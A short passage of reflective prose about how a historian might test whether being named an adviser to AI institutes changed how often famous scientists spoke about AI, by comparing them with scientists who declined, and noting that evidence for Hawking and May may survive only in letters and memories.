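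The institutes presumably invited some scientists who declined to become advisers, and a list of them might be the most useful one. They would be similar to the advisers in fame and in the founders' opinion of them. If they went on to speak about AI as often as the advisers did, the title of adviser probably made little difference. The comparison would be imperfect because some may have declined because they thought the subject was silly, but their replies to the invitation might show that.

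Some of this evidence may already be lost. Hawking died in 2018 and May in 2020, so for them a historian would have to rely on letters, emails and the memories of people who had asked for their help.
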